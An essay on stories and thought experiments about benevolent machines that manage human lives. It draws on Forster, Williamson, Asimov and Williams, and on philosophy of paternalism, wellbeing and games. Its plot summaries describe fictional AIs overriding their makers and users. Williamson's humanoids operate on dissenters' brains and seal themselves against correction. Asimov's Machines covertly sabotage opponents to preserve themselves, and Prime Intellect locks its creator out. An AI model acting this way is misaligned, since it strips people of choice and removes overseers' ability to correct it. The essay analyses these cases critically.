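# Stories and thought experiments about benevolent machines that manage human lives

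## What the stories have in common

For more than a century, writers and philosophers have imagined a power, usually a machine, that takes over people's lives for their own good. In an early example, E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), Vashti lives in a small underground room where buttons supply her with food, music, baths and the company of her friends. Her son asks her to cross the world to see him. She sets out, but the tunnel outside her door frightens her, and she tells him she is not well. He telegraphs a distant doctor, and at once an enormous apparatus drops from the ceiling. It lays a thermometer on her heart and cools her forehead while she lies powerless. The doctor sends medicine into her mouth, and when she has swallowed it, the apparatus goes back into the ceiling.

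Total care means that a powerful, well-meaning agent takes charge of all of a person's safety and happiness. The guardian is the machine, device or authority that provides this care. Forster's Machine fits these definitions only roughly, because he gives it no clear wishes of its own. Men built it, a Central Committee publishes its instruction book, and Vashti's reverence for it is not returned. Later stories made the guardian's good intentions explicit. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947), the robots sincerely follow the motto on their chests, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm".

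In most of these stories, the guardian is kind and good at its job, whereas in many stories about dangerous machines the danger comes from malice or malfunction. Readers have to work out for themselves what, if anything, is wrong with the life the guardian provides.

### Paternalism, autonomy and wellbeing

Part of the unease is about paternalism, which is interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. Peter Suber's *Paternalism* (1999) traces the controversy about it to the pairing of a benevolent end with coercive means. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, if that person has not consented to it, and if the only reason for it is a belief that it will do that person good. The apparatus in Vashti's ceiling seems to meet this definition, since it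 pins her down to give her medicine for her own benefit and nobody asked her. The definition doesn't require the person to refuse. People who never learn of an interference have not consented to it, so a guardian that works in secret is still paternalistic.

Dworkin separates mistakes about facts from mistakes about values, and guardians in fiction tend to start by preventing the first kind and then move on to the second. Suppose a man is about to jump from a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground. A "weak" paternalist will hold him back, since the jump would defeat his own purposes. If he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only a "strong" paternalist, who is willing to overrule people's ends as well as their means, will stop him.

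Autonomy is running one's own life by one's own judgement and values. It is easy to confuse with freedom. John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) connects freedom with the ability to act, and autonomy with whether the desires behind the action are really the person's own. A woman who wants to leave a room and finds the door locked has lost some freedom. If someone drugs her so that she never again wants to leave, she has lost autonomy, even if the door is open. Most accounts of autonomy include competence, such as the capacity to reason and to control oneself, and authenticity, which many philosophers explain as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and endorse them.

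Philosophers disagree about whether a person is still autonomous if, after reflection and under no pressure, she hands the running of her life to another. The question matters a good deal for total care. Some say she is not autonomous, however freely she chose. Their critics reply that on this view "autonomous" becomes a term of approval for the ways of living that a particular theorist likes.

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Any guardian has to work from some view of wellbeing, and philosophers usually sort these views into three kinds. They differ over how well life goes for a man whose friends are warm and attentive but secretly despise him, if he never finds out.

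- Hedonism about wellbeing is the view that only pleasure and pain, as felt, make a life go better or worse for the person living it. The man enjoys the company, so he has lost nothing.
- Desire-satisfaction theory is the view that a life goes well for a person to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. He wanted real friends and does not have them, so his life is going worse than he thinks.
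- Objective list theories hold that some things, friendship and knowledge for instance, are good for people in their own right, whatever those people happen to feel or want. He lacks friendship, and would lack it even if he had never cared for company.

All three theories of well-being have problems. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, Roger Crisp asks the hedonist to compare eighty years of a fulfilling human life with the life of an oyster that feels very faint pleasure and can live as long as one likes. If only the quantity of pleasure counts, a long enough oyster life must be the better choice, but many people would refuse it at any length. To show a problem for desire theories, Crisp describes an orphan who began training as a monk very young. Offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, the young man stays because he has no idea what those lives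 would be like. He gets what he wants, but he might have been better off outside. Some desire theorists respond by counting only the desires that people would have if they knew all the relevant facts.

The usual objection to objective list theories of wellbeing is that they are élitist, and a guardian with a list does sound like the most overbearing kind. Crisp replies that autonomy can go on the list, in which case living one's own life for oneself is part of what is good for a person. He also argues that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so someone can have very definite opinions about what is good for other people and still believe that nobody may force it on them.

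A critic of total care might be making either of two different complaints. One is that the managed life is worse for the person who lives it, because it lacks something that belongs in a good life. The other is that the guardian had no right to manage the person's life, even though the person may well be better off. Fiction writers seldom say which complaint they have in mind.

### Thought experiments and stories

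In a thought experiment, the philosopher usually states what the reader should take as true, for example that a device never errs. This is called a stipulation. The reader then judges the imagined case. A judgement made before anyone has given an argument is called an intuition, and the philosopher uses it to support a principle, though philosophers disagree about whether intuitions are evidence at all.

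James Robert Brown and Yiftach Fehige discuss a famous moral example by Judith Thomson in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996). Music lovers break into a sleeper's home and connect the sleeper's body to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless the two stay connected for nine months. Thomson expects readers to judge that staying connected would be very generous but not obligatory. From this she concludes that a right to life does not include a right to whatever one needs to stay alive, so abortion may be permissible even if a fetus has a right to life.

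An opponent can attack the set-up or the inference, or retell the case. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey. It seems obvious that she learns something when she first sees a red tomato. Daniel Dennett retold the story with a bright blue banana instead. In his version, Mary sees through the trick immediately because she already knows all about colour, and she learns nothing.

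Stipulations can also leave out a fact that matters. In the "ticking bomb" case, torturing a suspect is the only way to stop a terrorist attack, and readers are supposed to conclude that torture is permissible in principle. Alex Fisher's *In defence of fictional examples* discusses Katherine Furman's objection that the case leaves out how poorly torture works as a way of getting true information. Stories that stipulate an infallible guardian deserve the same suspicion.

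A story adds characters, a plot and a tone of voice to a thought experiment, and its author normally leaves the principle unstated. De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, think these additions are worth having because readers become emotionally involved and feel less need to settle on a single answer. Most readers of the trolley problem say that one should divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and they aren't troubled by the answer. In De Smedt and De Cruz's example, an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, the leaders of a fleet in flight save 47,973 people by blowing up a liner that may have 1,345 passengers on board. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost is much higher than in the trolley problem, but the president still keeps a paper with the ship's name on her desk.

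*Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* makes the opposing case that fiction should bias readers more than a bare thought experiment does, because it is full of variables that a successful experiment has to leave out. The first page of *The Machine Stops* supports this. Forster calls Vashti "a swaddled lump of flesh" and compares her face to a fungus before she has said a word. A philosopher who wanted to know whether her life was good for her would leave out these descriptions. They would also have to leave out the ending, in which the Machine breaks down, because a reader who comes to hate the Machine may only hate the idea of depending on something that breaks. That objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to a machine that keeps working.

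### From Tocqueville to the machines

The idea of a benevolent guardian that manages people's lives is older than the computer. In *Democracy in America* (1840), the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville tried to describe a kind of oppression that he thought the words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit. He imagined a multitude of similar people, busy with small pleasures, under "an immense and tutelary power" (tutelary means acting as a guardian) that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". This power would willingly work for people's happiness, but it would be the only judge of what that happiness was. He compared it to a parent who aims to keep children from ever growing up. Its only remaining task would be to spare people "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living".

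Tocqueville's argument depends on the claim that people who have to give way every day in small matters slowly lose the ability to think and act for themselves. He thought obedience on a few great occasions did limited damage. In his view, elections do not prevent this loss, because people leave their dependence only long enough to vote, and console themselves with having chosen their own guardians. Eventually they will vote badly too, since they have given up governing themselves in everything else. He conceded that an elected guardian is much better than one who answers to nobody. His remedies were elected local bodies, private associations, strong courts and, above all, a free press.

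This guardian was a government, and governments are clumsy. Tocqueville himself pointed out that no Roman emperor could have directed the private life of every subject, for want of information and of administrative means. A thinking machine removes that obstacle, and most of the later guardians are machines. The main works, in order of date, are these:

- *Brave New World* (1932), Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that breeds and trains its citizens to like their lives.
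- "With Folded Hands" (1947), Williamson's story about robots that will let nobody run a risk.
- The experience machine (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device for giving people whatever experiences they like while they float in a tank.
- The Culture novels (from 1987), in which Iain M. Banks has vastly intelligent machines run a society whose members do much as they please.
- *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (online in 2002), Roger Williams's novel about a computer that will not let anyone die.
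- "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story about an AI that makes people happy in a way they never asked for.
- "The Whispering Earring" (2012), Scott Alexander's short tale about a piece of jewellery that gives unerring advice.

### Five questions for every case

A world state and an earring do not have much in common as guardians, so it helps to put the same questions to each.

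1. Is the guardian right about people's interests? It may be right about the facts, such as which foods shorten a life, and wrong about how much a long life matters.
2. Did the people consent? Tocqueville's voters did, in a way, and their case is a warning about how much a guardian can build on a single yes.
3. Can they exit? An exit is a real and affordable option to leave the guardian's care. An unlocked door is no exit if there is nothing to live on outside.
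4. Does the guardian alter their minds? If so, their own satisfaction is poor evidence that all is well, because the guardian may have shaped the judgement by which they declare themselves satisfied.
5. Can anyone correct it? Vashti finds her bed too large. Complaint is useless, because beds are the same size all over the world and a different one would mean vast alterations to the Machine. She has no wish to leave. She would just like a smaller bed.

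The answers need not agree, even in an ordinary family. A man of thirty might live with a strict and loving mother who holds his bank card, reads his messages, and has stopped him from joining a touring band by refusing to release his savings. Dworkin reports that John Stuart Mill placed the burden of proof on those who resist paternalism towards a child, but on those who practise it towards an adult of sound mind. By that standard, the mother has to justify her control over her son.

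She is right about money. Her son has run up debts twice and badly wants to be clear of them, so keeping the card from him serves his own goal. But they disagree about the band because she values a steady job and he values music, and no fact about what touring musicians earn can settle which of them is right. He also consented to only part of what she does. He asked her to take the card, but he never agreed to let her read his messages, and for the first year he didn't know that she did.

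He can legally leave tomorrow, but he needs a deposit for a flat and the money is on the card. In practice, whether he can leave depends on the goodwill of the person he would be leaving.

It is hardest to judge whether she has altered his mind. She brought him up and so shaped what he wants, as all parents do, but people raised by parents can still be autonomous. It matters more whether he can now examine what she taught him and reject some of it. Tocqueville's worry about habit applies to their household too if she has exaggerated the dangers of the world to keep him at home, or if years of deferring to her have left him unable to make ordinary decisions, such as choosing a dentist.

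The mother who manages her son's money is much easier to correct than most guardians in fiction. Her son can argue with her and sometimes wins, and his sister can take his side. He is the account holder, so the bank will issue him a new card if he asks. Eventually his mother will also be too old to manage money.

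## Protection without consent: "With Folded Hands"

The robots in "With Folded Hands" are much harder to correct than a strict mother, though they are first presented as a product for sale. Astounding Science Fiction ran Williamson's novelette in 1947, and Moskowitz later reprinted it in *Doorway Into Time*. The story follows Underhill, a small-town dealer in clumsy household androids. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a gleaming shop on a lot that was vacant the week before. A slim black robot, called a "humanoid", greets him by name. It explains that the Humanoid Institute employs no human salesmen and offers him a free home trial with no payment down.

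### From free trial to total care

The next day a humanoid asks Underhill to sign over all his property in exchange for its service. He says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself. It answers that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, the command printed on every humanoid's chest: to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. Driving home in a rage, he runs a stop light, and another humanoid pulls him over. It doesn't want to punish him, but says that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

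A third humanoid is waiting in Underhill's kitchen. His wife Aurora has accepted the trial, and it cannot leave unless she asks it to. By dinner time it has cleaned the house, given their daughter a music lesson and done Aurora's hair. Underhill wants it gone, but he gives in at the first sign of her tears. The family never consents to anything beyond this trial, which Aurora accepted without knowing what it would turn into. Underhill never signs, so the humanoids bankrupt him through courts whose judges already have humanoid assistants.

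The humanoids impose their prohibitions one at a time. They rebuild the house with doors that have no knobs, and when Underhill asks to get into his own bathroom, they tell him that human beings do not need to open doors. He cannot work the taps or windows either, because somebody might drown or jump. They take away his tools, along with the darts and the archery set. When he bitterly asks for wooden blocks, a humanoid says they are dangerously hard and offers him plastic ones.

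Aurora loses her kitchen, her sewing needles and her car. She turns to novels, but the humanoids take those too, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. Then they take her sweets, since "the slightest degree of overweight reduces life-expectancy". When she tearfully asks her husband whether they can ever get rid of the humanoids, the one at his elbow replies that its function is to serve all men, forever. The promise to leave at her request evidently no longer holds. Their ten-year-old son, Frank, loses his football and his skates and tries to run away, but a humanoid recognises him on the road and takes him back to school.

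Their daughter Gay gives up the violin, although nobody has forbidden it, because her new teachers play so well that she sees no point in practising. Williamson is describing a separate loss, which relaxing the rules would not repair. It is also less certain than the others, since people still play chess long after computers became unbeatable at it.

### Sledge and the people who stay unhappy

Aurora has let the rooms over the garage to a sick old man called Sledge, who eventually tells Underhill that he invented the humanoids. On the distant planet Wing IV, he had published abstract physics that turned out to describe a weapon, and the war that followed destroyed nearly all life there. He lost faith in people and built robots that could save men from themselves. He put them all under the control of one central brain, which he designed so that no human could tamper with it.

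Years later a man broke into Sledge's office, screaming that he had come to set men free, and shot at him. The humanoids rushed the man to an operating room. When Sledge next saw him, he had a silly grin and kept whispering that he liked the humanoids. The humanoids told Sledge that many others had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis before they could be happy under the Directive. Sledge toured the planet and found people sitting idle, with science forbidden, sex supervised and suicide prevented.

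Sledge tried to amend the Directive so that people could risk their lives if they pleased. He had given himself an immunity that barred any humanoid from touching him or entering his rooms unless he asked. The humanoids ignored it as soon as he approached the crucial relays, and sent him into exile. Now, with Underhill's help, he builds a device on the kitchen table to destroy the central brain from 109 light-years away. He switches it on, and the humanoids across the alley go on working. They had learned from the equipment of the man who tried to kill him how to shield the brain. They knew about his project all along, and let him finish because they wanted the device as a source of power.

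Sledge collapses, and the humanoid beside him does nothing, because the danger to the Directive is over and his immunity again forbids it to help him. The humanoids carry him off only after he renounces his immunity. The next day Underhill finds him in hospital, pink and cheerful, with the back of his head bandaged. A humanoid says it has removed a benign tumour that made Sledge imagine he had designed the humanoids and disliked the Directive. Sledge remarks that whoever did design them, they're pretty wonderful. On the drive home, the humanoid notices Underhill shaking and asks what is wrong. Underhill replies that he has just discovered he is perfectly happy and that it won't have to operate, then folds his hands on his knees because there is nothing left for them to do.

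### Why Williamson wrote it

In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson said he wrote the story immediately after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had begun to haunt people's imaginations. It came from a general feeling that things invented with the best intentions might turn out disastrously. An abandoned fragment about an astronaut, whose robot companion could stand heat, cold and radiation that would kill a man, made him think about how inferior people are to machines in many ways. In his notes, he described the theme as a perfect machine that would prove perfectly destructive.

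He recognised another source of the story only much later. He had spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of northern Mexico, where his mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers. His father built a crib, and his mother kept him in it too long. He told McCaffery that this left him with a deep distrust of benevolent protection and the frustration of being hemmed in by people he couldn't hate because he loved them. He admitted that the floor was mud and really did have scorpions on it. His mother was right about the danger, but she should have changed how she protected him once he needed to crawl.

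### How the Directive produces the result

"Serve and obey" comes first in the motto, but the humanoids put guarding people ahead of obeying them whenever the two conflict. They still follow orders that don't reduce anyone's safety. One answers "At your service" when told to call a doctor, but it would have to refuse an order to leave Aurora her needles. The Directive also sets no minimum for harm, so a splinter counts as well as a car crash, and it doesn't account for what a person gains from a risky activity.

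A simple example shows the effect of that last omission. Suppose an activity is worth *v* to the person who does it and has a probability *p* of causing an injury of severity *h*. The expected harm is *p* times *h*, and a sensible person goes ahead when *v* is larger than that. A guardian that gives *v* no weight considers only the expected harm, which it can always reduce to zero by forbidding the activity. Nearly every activity carries some risk of injury, so the guardian forbids nearly everything.

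Now let the guardian multiply *v* by some weight *w*, and allow the activity when *w* times *v* is larger than *p* times *h*.

| Activity | *v* | *p* | *h* | *p* × *h* | Allowed when *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking dinner | 4 | 1 in 500 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| A game of football | 10 | 1 in 100 | 200 | 2 | 0.2 |
| A drive in the country | 5 | 1 in 50,000 | 200,000 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Football with concussion | 10 | 1 in 10 | 500 | 50 | 5 |

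At a weight of 0.1, Aurora can use her kitchen again, but Frank still can't play football. At 0.5, Frank can play, but Aurora still can't drive. At 1, the guardian allows exactly what a well-informed person would choose, so it stops only the game with concussion.

So a great deal depends on who sets the weight. Sledge left it out, apparently without noticing, which set it at zero, and then sealed the brain so that nobody could add it. Even a guardian with a weight of 1 has to get *v* from somewhere. It can ask Frank, who will say that football is worth 10. But if it makes its own estimate and decides that a ball game can't be worth more than 1, it will ban football and believe it has taken his interests fully into account.

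The humanoids do claim to care about happiness as well as safety, and that ought to hold them back. Losing football makes Frank miserable. If the misery costs 5 and the expected injury only 2, the ban does more harm than the game. But a guardian that can operate on Frank's brain can bring the 5 down to nothing, and then the ban comes out ahead again. The surgery is what allows the prohibitions to go on without end. (Altering people so that they stay content is the principal method of government in *Brave New World*.)

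The humanoids are slightly less strict than the formula. They ration alcohol rather than ban it, and they let people walk in the park, perhaps because the benefit to the heart outweighs the risk of an ankle injury.

### Asimov's machines

Isaac Asimov was publishing robot stories in the same years, and collected them in 1950 as *I, Robot*. His robots obey Three Laws. *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) compares these with Williamson's Directive. The First Law forbids a robot to hurt anyone or, through inaction, to let anyone come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the others.

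Without the clause about inaction, a robot would only have to avoid hurting Frank itself, and it could watch him play from the touchline. With the clause, it must prevent every injury it can, and Frank can't order it to go away because the First Law outranks the Second. Williamson's word "guard" has the same effect. Stoddard observes that the two writers start from much the same rules and arrive at opposite societies. The difference comes from what Asimov has his robots count as harm, not from the wording of the Laws. His robots let people keep their needles because he doesn't have them count a pricked finger as harm.

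In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the guardians are four sets of giant computers, called the Machines, that guide the economies of the world's four regions. Small errors have begun to appear, and the World Coordinator investigates. Each error turns out to hurt the business of an executive who belongs to a society opposed to the Machines, and to weaken that person's influence. The Machines are making the errors deliberately. They have concluded that humanity needs them, so they protect themselves for humanity's sake, as gently as possible. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that they don't explain this because knowing it would hurt people's pride, and they count unhappiness as a harm.

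The Machines are milder guardians than the humanoids because they tolerate small harms, and would let Frank keep his football. But they are harder to resist, because Underhill at least knows what has happened to him, while an executive who loses a contract blames bad luck. Such executives aren't victims of paternalism as Dworkin defines it, since the Machines demote them for other people's good. Humanity as a whole is a victim of it, because the Machines steer everyone for everyone's benefit without asking anyone.

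Stoddard reads both writers politically. He sees Asimov's Machines as the planned economy as its supporters saw it, and the humanoids as the planned economy as its opponents did, down to the transfer of all private property to a single owner. The bankruptcy scenes fit this reading well. Talking to McCaffery, Williamson traced the story to the bomb and the crib and did not mention economic planning, but his account of his motives does not rule out Stoddard's reading. In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Roger Williams later gave the Three Laws to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task.

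### A second ending

Williamson returned to the robots in a novel, *The Humanoids* (1949), and readers have disagreed about its ending. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, was interested in Duke University's experiments on telepathy and similar powers, and suggested that people might develop such powers to use against the humanoids. Williamson told McCaffery that he had planned a much darker ending, in which the humanoids would acquire the powers themselves and use them to brainwash everyone. The last pages would show the result from the viewpoint of people who now believed they were happy. He admitted that the ending he wrote was ambiguous, and no two of the about fifty newspaper reviews he saw interpreted it the same way.

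The disagreement has continued. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing the 1996 edition of *The Humanoids*, calls the original novelette's conclusion chilling and finds the novel more hopeful. A reader reviewing the book on Worlds Without End compares its ending to that of George Orwell's *1984*, in which the broken hero comes to love his oppressor, but found the case for the robots quite persuasive at times. Stoddard thinks the approval of the humanoids could be sincere or grimly ironic.

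Williamson's stated plan favours the grim reading, but he had some sympathy for the other side. According to Fantasy Literature's review of his 1980 sequel, *The Humanoid Touch*, a humanoid argues near the end that democracies are suicidal because they combine high technology with aggressive individualism. Williamson said something similar in the interview: people have inherited aggressive instincts, they now have nuclear weapons, and Western society has exaggerated the freedom of the individual. He added that he valued that freedom and would be sorry to see it go.

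### Protection, limits and appeal

"With Folded Hands" does not seem to be an argument against protecting people from themselves in general. McCaffery suggested to Williamson that the humanoids could stand for any safeguard that becomes constrictive, even a seat belt, and Williamson agreed. But he also accepted some limits, adding that total freedom can be as hazardous as total control. Most people accept seat belts and laws that require prescriptions for dangerous drugs. If protection itself were the fault, seat belts would be a small version of the same wrong, and few readers who shudder at the humanoids see them that way.

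The example with *v*, *p* and *h* helps explain why. A seat belt takes away a moment's comfort and removes a large part of the expected injury, and the driver can still drive. The humanoids deal with the same danger by taking the car. Drug laws take more from people than seat belts do, since they close off choices, but a patient can go to a doctor, and voters can change the law. A committed opponent of paternalism will answer, correctly, that getting used to a law doesn't make it just. Still, anyone whose argument relies on readers' horror at the confiscation of Aurora's needles can't simply ignore their calm about seat belts.

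The lack of appeal seems to be a deeper fault than protection without limit, because a badly chosen limit does lasting damage only if people can't revise it. A guardian with a weight of 0.5 would be easier to live with, but Aurora loves driving, and 0.5 is too low for driving. If that guardian were sealed as firmly as Sledge's, she could not get the number changed. She could not even get a hearing, because the humanoids treat disagreement as a symptom. When Underhill says that they are choking the life out of mankind, one of them replies that he lacks discrimination of good and evil, and that his effort to break the Directive proves it. By that reasoning, nobody could ever show that the Directive is wrong.

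An appeal would not help much, however, if the guardian could operate on the people who might make one. Sledge also had a serious reason for not allowing appeals. After the war, politicians and military adventurers wanted unrestricted robots so that they could loot the neighbouring planets. He sealed the brain to keep it out of their hands, and as far as Williamson tells us, this worked, and the humanoids never fought a war for anyone. Sledge calls the futility he later saw "something worse than war and crime and want and death", though somebody who had lost a family on Wing IV might disagree.

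Sledge could have sealed less, though. He could have kept anyone from using the robots as weapons without forbidding Frank to play football. He had even designed a suitable arrangement, an immunity that he kept for himself. For decades it let him live as badly as he liked, in rooms with cracked plaster and a door he could open. It failed only when he threatened the Directive itself. If he had extended it to every adult, Aurora could have kept the housekeeping and sent the robots away when they came for her needles. He would still have had to decide what to do about children, who can't judge every risk for themselves, and about people who wanted to be left alone to build a bomb.

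## Life where nothing can be lost: "The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect"

The humanoids ban football because somebody might get hurt, but a machine that could undo any injury would have no reason to ban it. In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Williams gives Asimov's Three Laws to such a machine, and it lets people do almost anything. He wrote the novel in 1994 and put it online in 2002. The jacket copy on his website describes a future without war, sickness or fear, in which the heroine can have anything she wants "except the sense that her life has meaning".

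### How Prime Intellect takes over

Lawrence, a computer scientist, builds Prime Intellect with a chip company's money. After a gunman shoots at him in a television studio, Lawrence wants to go back on stage, but Prime Intellect refuses to appear with him because the First Law outranks his orders. He is annoyed but also proud. Soon after, Prime Intellect discovers that its experimental chips let it rearrange matter at will.

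Lawrence hurries to add rules. Prime Intellect accepts one against altering a human being without permission, and another against interpreting a person's mind to predict what that person will do. It rejects a third, against manipulating people's surroundings without permission, because it is already handling an emergency. In a nearby hospital, a morphine overdose has stopped the heart of Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and full of tumours. Her nurse had been stealing her morphine, so she lacked the tolerance her chart implied. Prime Intellect restarts her heart, removes the drug and the tumours, and builds itself more processors to work out what else is wrong with her. It finds that the remaining problem is old age, which will happen to everyone unless something stops it. Lawrence could still try to shut it down with the circuit breakers, but he can't bring himself to destroy his life's work.

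Prime Intellect then rebuilds the universe as data under its own control, an event people call the Change. Nearly six hundred years later, nobody has died permanently. Some people live as animals, and some have no bodies. Caroline, young again, is a Death Jockey, one of a group that stages painful deaths for themselves as a sport. Under a contract with each of them, the machine doesn't intervene until the moment of death, then restores them. Caroline once used an open-ended contract to take revenge on the nurse, whose mind never recovered. Every contract since then has needed a time limit.

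When Caroline learns that the machine shut down life on four hundred other worlds during the Change, she sets out to confront Lawrence. He lives on an island, on a planet he designed to keep visitors away. She builds an outrigger canoe and spends 186 days rowing and sailing to him, but finds that he is almost as powerless as she is. Prime Intellect locked him out of its controls centuries ago, and he spends his days watching its internal numbers.

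The ending depends on a ratio that Prime Intellect calculates for any possible act, the harm of acting divided by the harm of not acting. It has to act if the ratio falls below 1. For reversing the Change, the ratio is 4.6. Caroline tells the machine that she is no longer human, because a human being needs "something to fight, to resist, to work for", and the ratio drops to 3.8. She then brings up the people who have learned to have the machine stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains, and who never do anything else. She says nobody comes back from that state, so eventually everyone will fall into it, and the Change will have destroyed more people than it saved. The ratio settles at 1.12.

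Lawrence says he agrees with her and orders the machine to start stimulating his own brain. The figure reaches 0.999. Prime Intellect must now reverse the Change, but it no longer has the resources to do so and breaks down. Lawrence and Caroline find themselves young and naked on an Earth with no other people, where they raise a family, grow old and die.

### What the rules explain and what Williams chose

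Much of this world follows from the Laws. The ban on death comes from the First Law's clause about inaction, and the granting of wishes comes from the Second. The contracts are a compromise between the two. If a Death Jockey changes her mind halfway and begs for rescue, the figure for stepping in falls to 1.06, so the machine only just stays out. The aliens lose because Lawrence's definition of "human" excludes them. What they have to lose counts for nothing, so even a tiny chance that they might one day harm people outweighs it.

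Lawrence also added two rules late on. One forbids Prime Intellect to alter people without permission, so nobody ends up like Sledge, smiling after an operation he never agreed to, and people in Cyberspace remain free to be unhappy. The other forbids it to work out which neurons do what, but a person can still name a neuron and order the machine to stimulate it, and this gap leads to the pleasure trap.

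Williams chose to make his main characters miserable. Lawrence tells Caroline that most people are glad to be rid of pain and death, but the plot follows the exceptions. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams explains that his characters are angry because they can no longer grow in the direction that interests them. Lawrence can't fix the computer. A character called Fred can't kill anybody, and his frustration is a poor reason to bring back death.

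Williams also chose to make the pleasure trap look inescapable. Caroline's prediction depends on the chance of falling in staying high forever. If one person in a hundred falls in each century, about 37 per cent of people are left after 10,000 years and almost nobody after 100,000. But the people who hold out longest may be those who are least tempted, so the rate could fall over time. If it starts at one in a hundred and halves every century, about 98 per cent of people never fall in. Caroline gives the machine no evidence about the rate, and she and Lawrence have both resisted for nearly six centuries.

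In *Technical Background*, Williams says that he didn't really agree with the novel's depressing point about people and technology when he wrote it, and that this was one reason he never tried very hard to publish it. He still thinks the point deserves an answer.

### The argument from loss of stakes

Caroline's speech contains an argument that many critics of total care have found attractive. It can be set out in four steps:

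1. A life has meaning only if the person achieves something.
2. Nothing is an achievement unless it involves real difficulty or real risk.
3. The guardian takes away difficulty and risk.
4. So a life in the guardian's care has no meaning.

Friendship is a problem for the first premise. Two women who have met for lunch every week for three hundred years haven't achieved much by it, but the friendship could be one of the best things in both their lives. Hurka (2019) counts success at something difficult as one of several human goods, alongside pleasure, understanding and love. A defender of the argument can reply that the lunches make life good without making it meaningful, but then has to explain why people with good lives should mind if those lives aren't meaningful.

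Friendship also casts doubt on the third premise. Prime Intellect can't alter either woman without her permission, so it can't make one of them like the other, and either could lose the other's friendship no matter how safe they both are.

Difficulty and risk are different things, though the second premise treats them as interchangeable. Chess, for example, is hard even when losing has no consequences. The best example in the novel is Caroline's voyage, which took months of planning and hard rowing even though the worst that could happen to her was failure. Eight people had reached Lawrence before her, by repairing a wrecked spaceship. Five of them had come only to see whether they could do it, and they congratulated him on an excellent puzzle and left.

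Williams knew casino card counters so skilled that they could barely hide their boredom while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. Money alone didn't keep them interested once the game had become easy. The stakes were smaller than they looked, though, because the players knew they would come out ahead in the end. Blackjack is simple enough to master completely, but Williams worries most that someone who lives forever might master everything else too. He suggests that immortals would need to forget gradually or be reset periodically.

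Mathematics seems much less likely to run out. A mathematician in Cyberspace can struggle with a proof for years, and the understanding she reaches is her own. But if the machine already has the proof, she isn't discovering anything for anyone else, and whenever she gets stuck she has to resist asking for the answer. Painting is also as hard as ever, but anyone who wants a better picture can have one at once. So the third premise is false as it stands, because the guardian leaves plenty of difficulty in the world, though it makes nearly all of it optional.

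### Games in Utopia

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought optional difficulty was enough. His dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978) defends the idle insect of Aesop's fable and defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but she accepts rules that forbid this because without them there would be no golf. In Suits's Utopia, people can order a house by telepathy, but one man builds his own because carpentry takes more skill.

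Suits went further and concluded that games would be the only worthwhile activity left. According to *Are there really games in Utopia?* (Erspamer and Ridge, 2021), he believed that art, love and friendship would disappear along with scarcity. The women at lunch make that hard to accept, since neither is there because of a shortage.

Erspamer and Ridge also found a contradiction in the theory. Suits says that the rules of a game must forbid efficient means, and he defines efficiency as using as little as possible of a limited resource. Utopia has no limited resources, so by his own definitions it has no games. The shortages that games create, such as having only four aces in the pack, don't solve the problem. If the goal is to get a ball into a hole, Utopians have unlimited ways of doing it, and if the goal is to win at golf, there is no quicker way for the rules to forbid, because someone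 who cheats hasn't won. Erspamer and Ridge suggest adopting Thomas Hurka's revision, in which players accept the rules for the sake of the challenge. Getting a hole-in-one with a club is hard even when resources are unlimited. On this account, the mistake was in Suits's definition, and Utopians could apparently still play golf.

Hurka and Tasioulas disagree in *Games and the Good* about why difficulty should be worth having, and Hurka's half of the paper offers a simple model. Each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated successes are worth 7. If the same seven form a pyramid, with two small goals serving each of two larger ones and the larger two serving one at the top, the bottom row is worth 4, the middle row 6 and the top goal 7, which makes 17. The total doesn't depend on danger or on whether anybody needed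 the result, so Caroline's canoe scores the same as a fishing boat of equal complexity.

But Hurka doesn't think the two are equal overall. Utopians could follow all the procedures of farming or medicine, but if a button produces food and cures diseases, their work would feed and heal nobody, so it would lack a value that a farmer's or a doctor's work has today. He adds that Utopia might still be the better world, just as a perfect world could be better despite having no compassion for real pain.

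According to the abstract of Hurka and Tasioulas, Tasioulas argues in his reply that the main good in a game is play and that achievement is secondary. If he is right, a cheerful afternoon of bad tennis needs no defence, and the argument from loss of stakes is wrong to start from achievement.

Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) sets out a further objection from the philosopher Christopher Yorke. Suits urges people to start inventing wonderful games for Utopia now, but never says what those games would be like, so Yorke doubts that anyone can understand what Suits is recommending. Existing games would probably be enough for the first century or so. The objection is stronger over thousands of years, when Williams's worry about mastery applies again.

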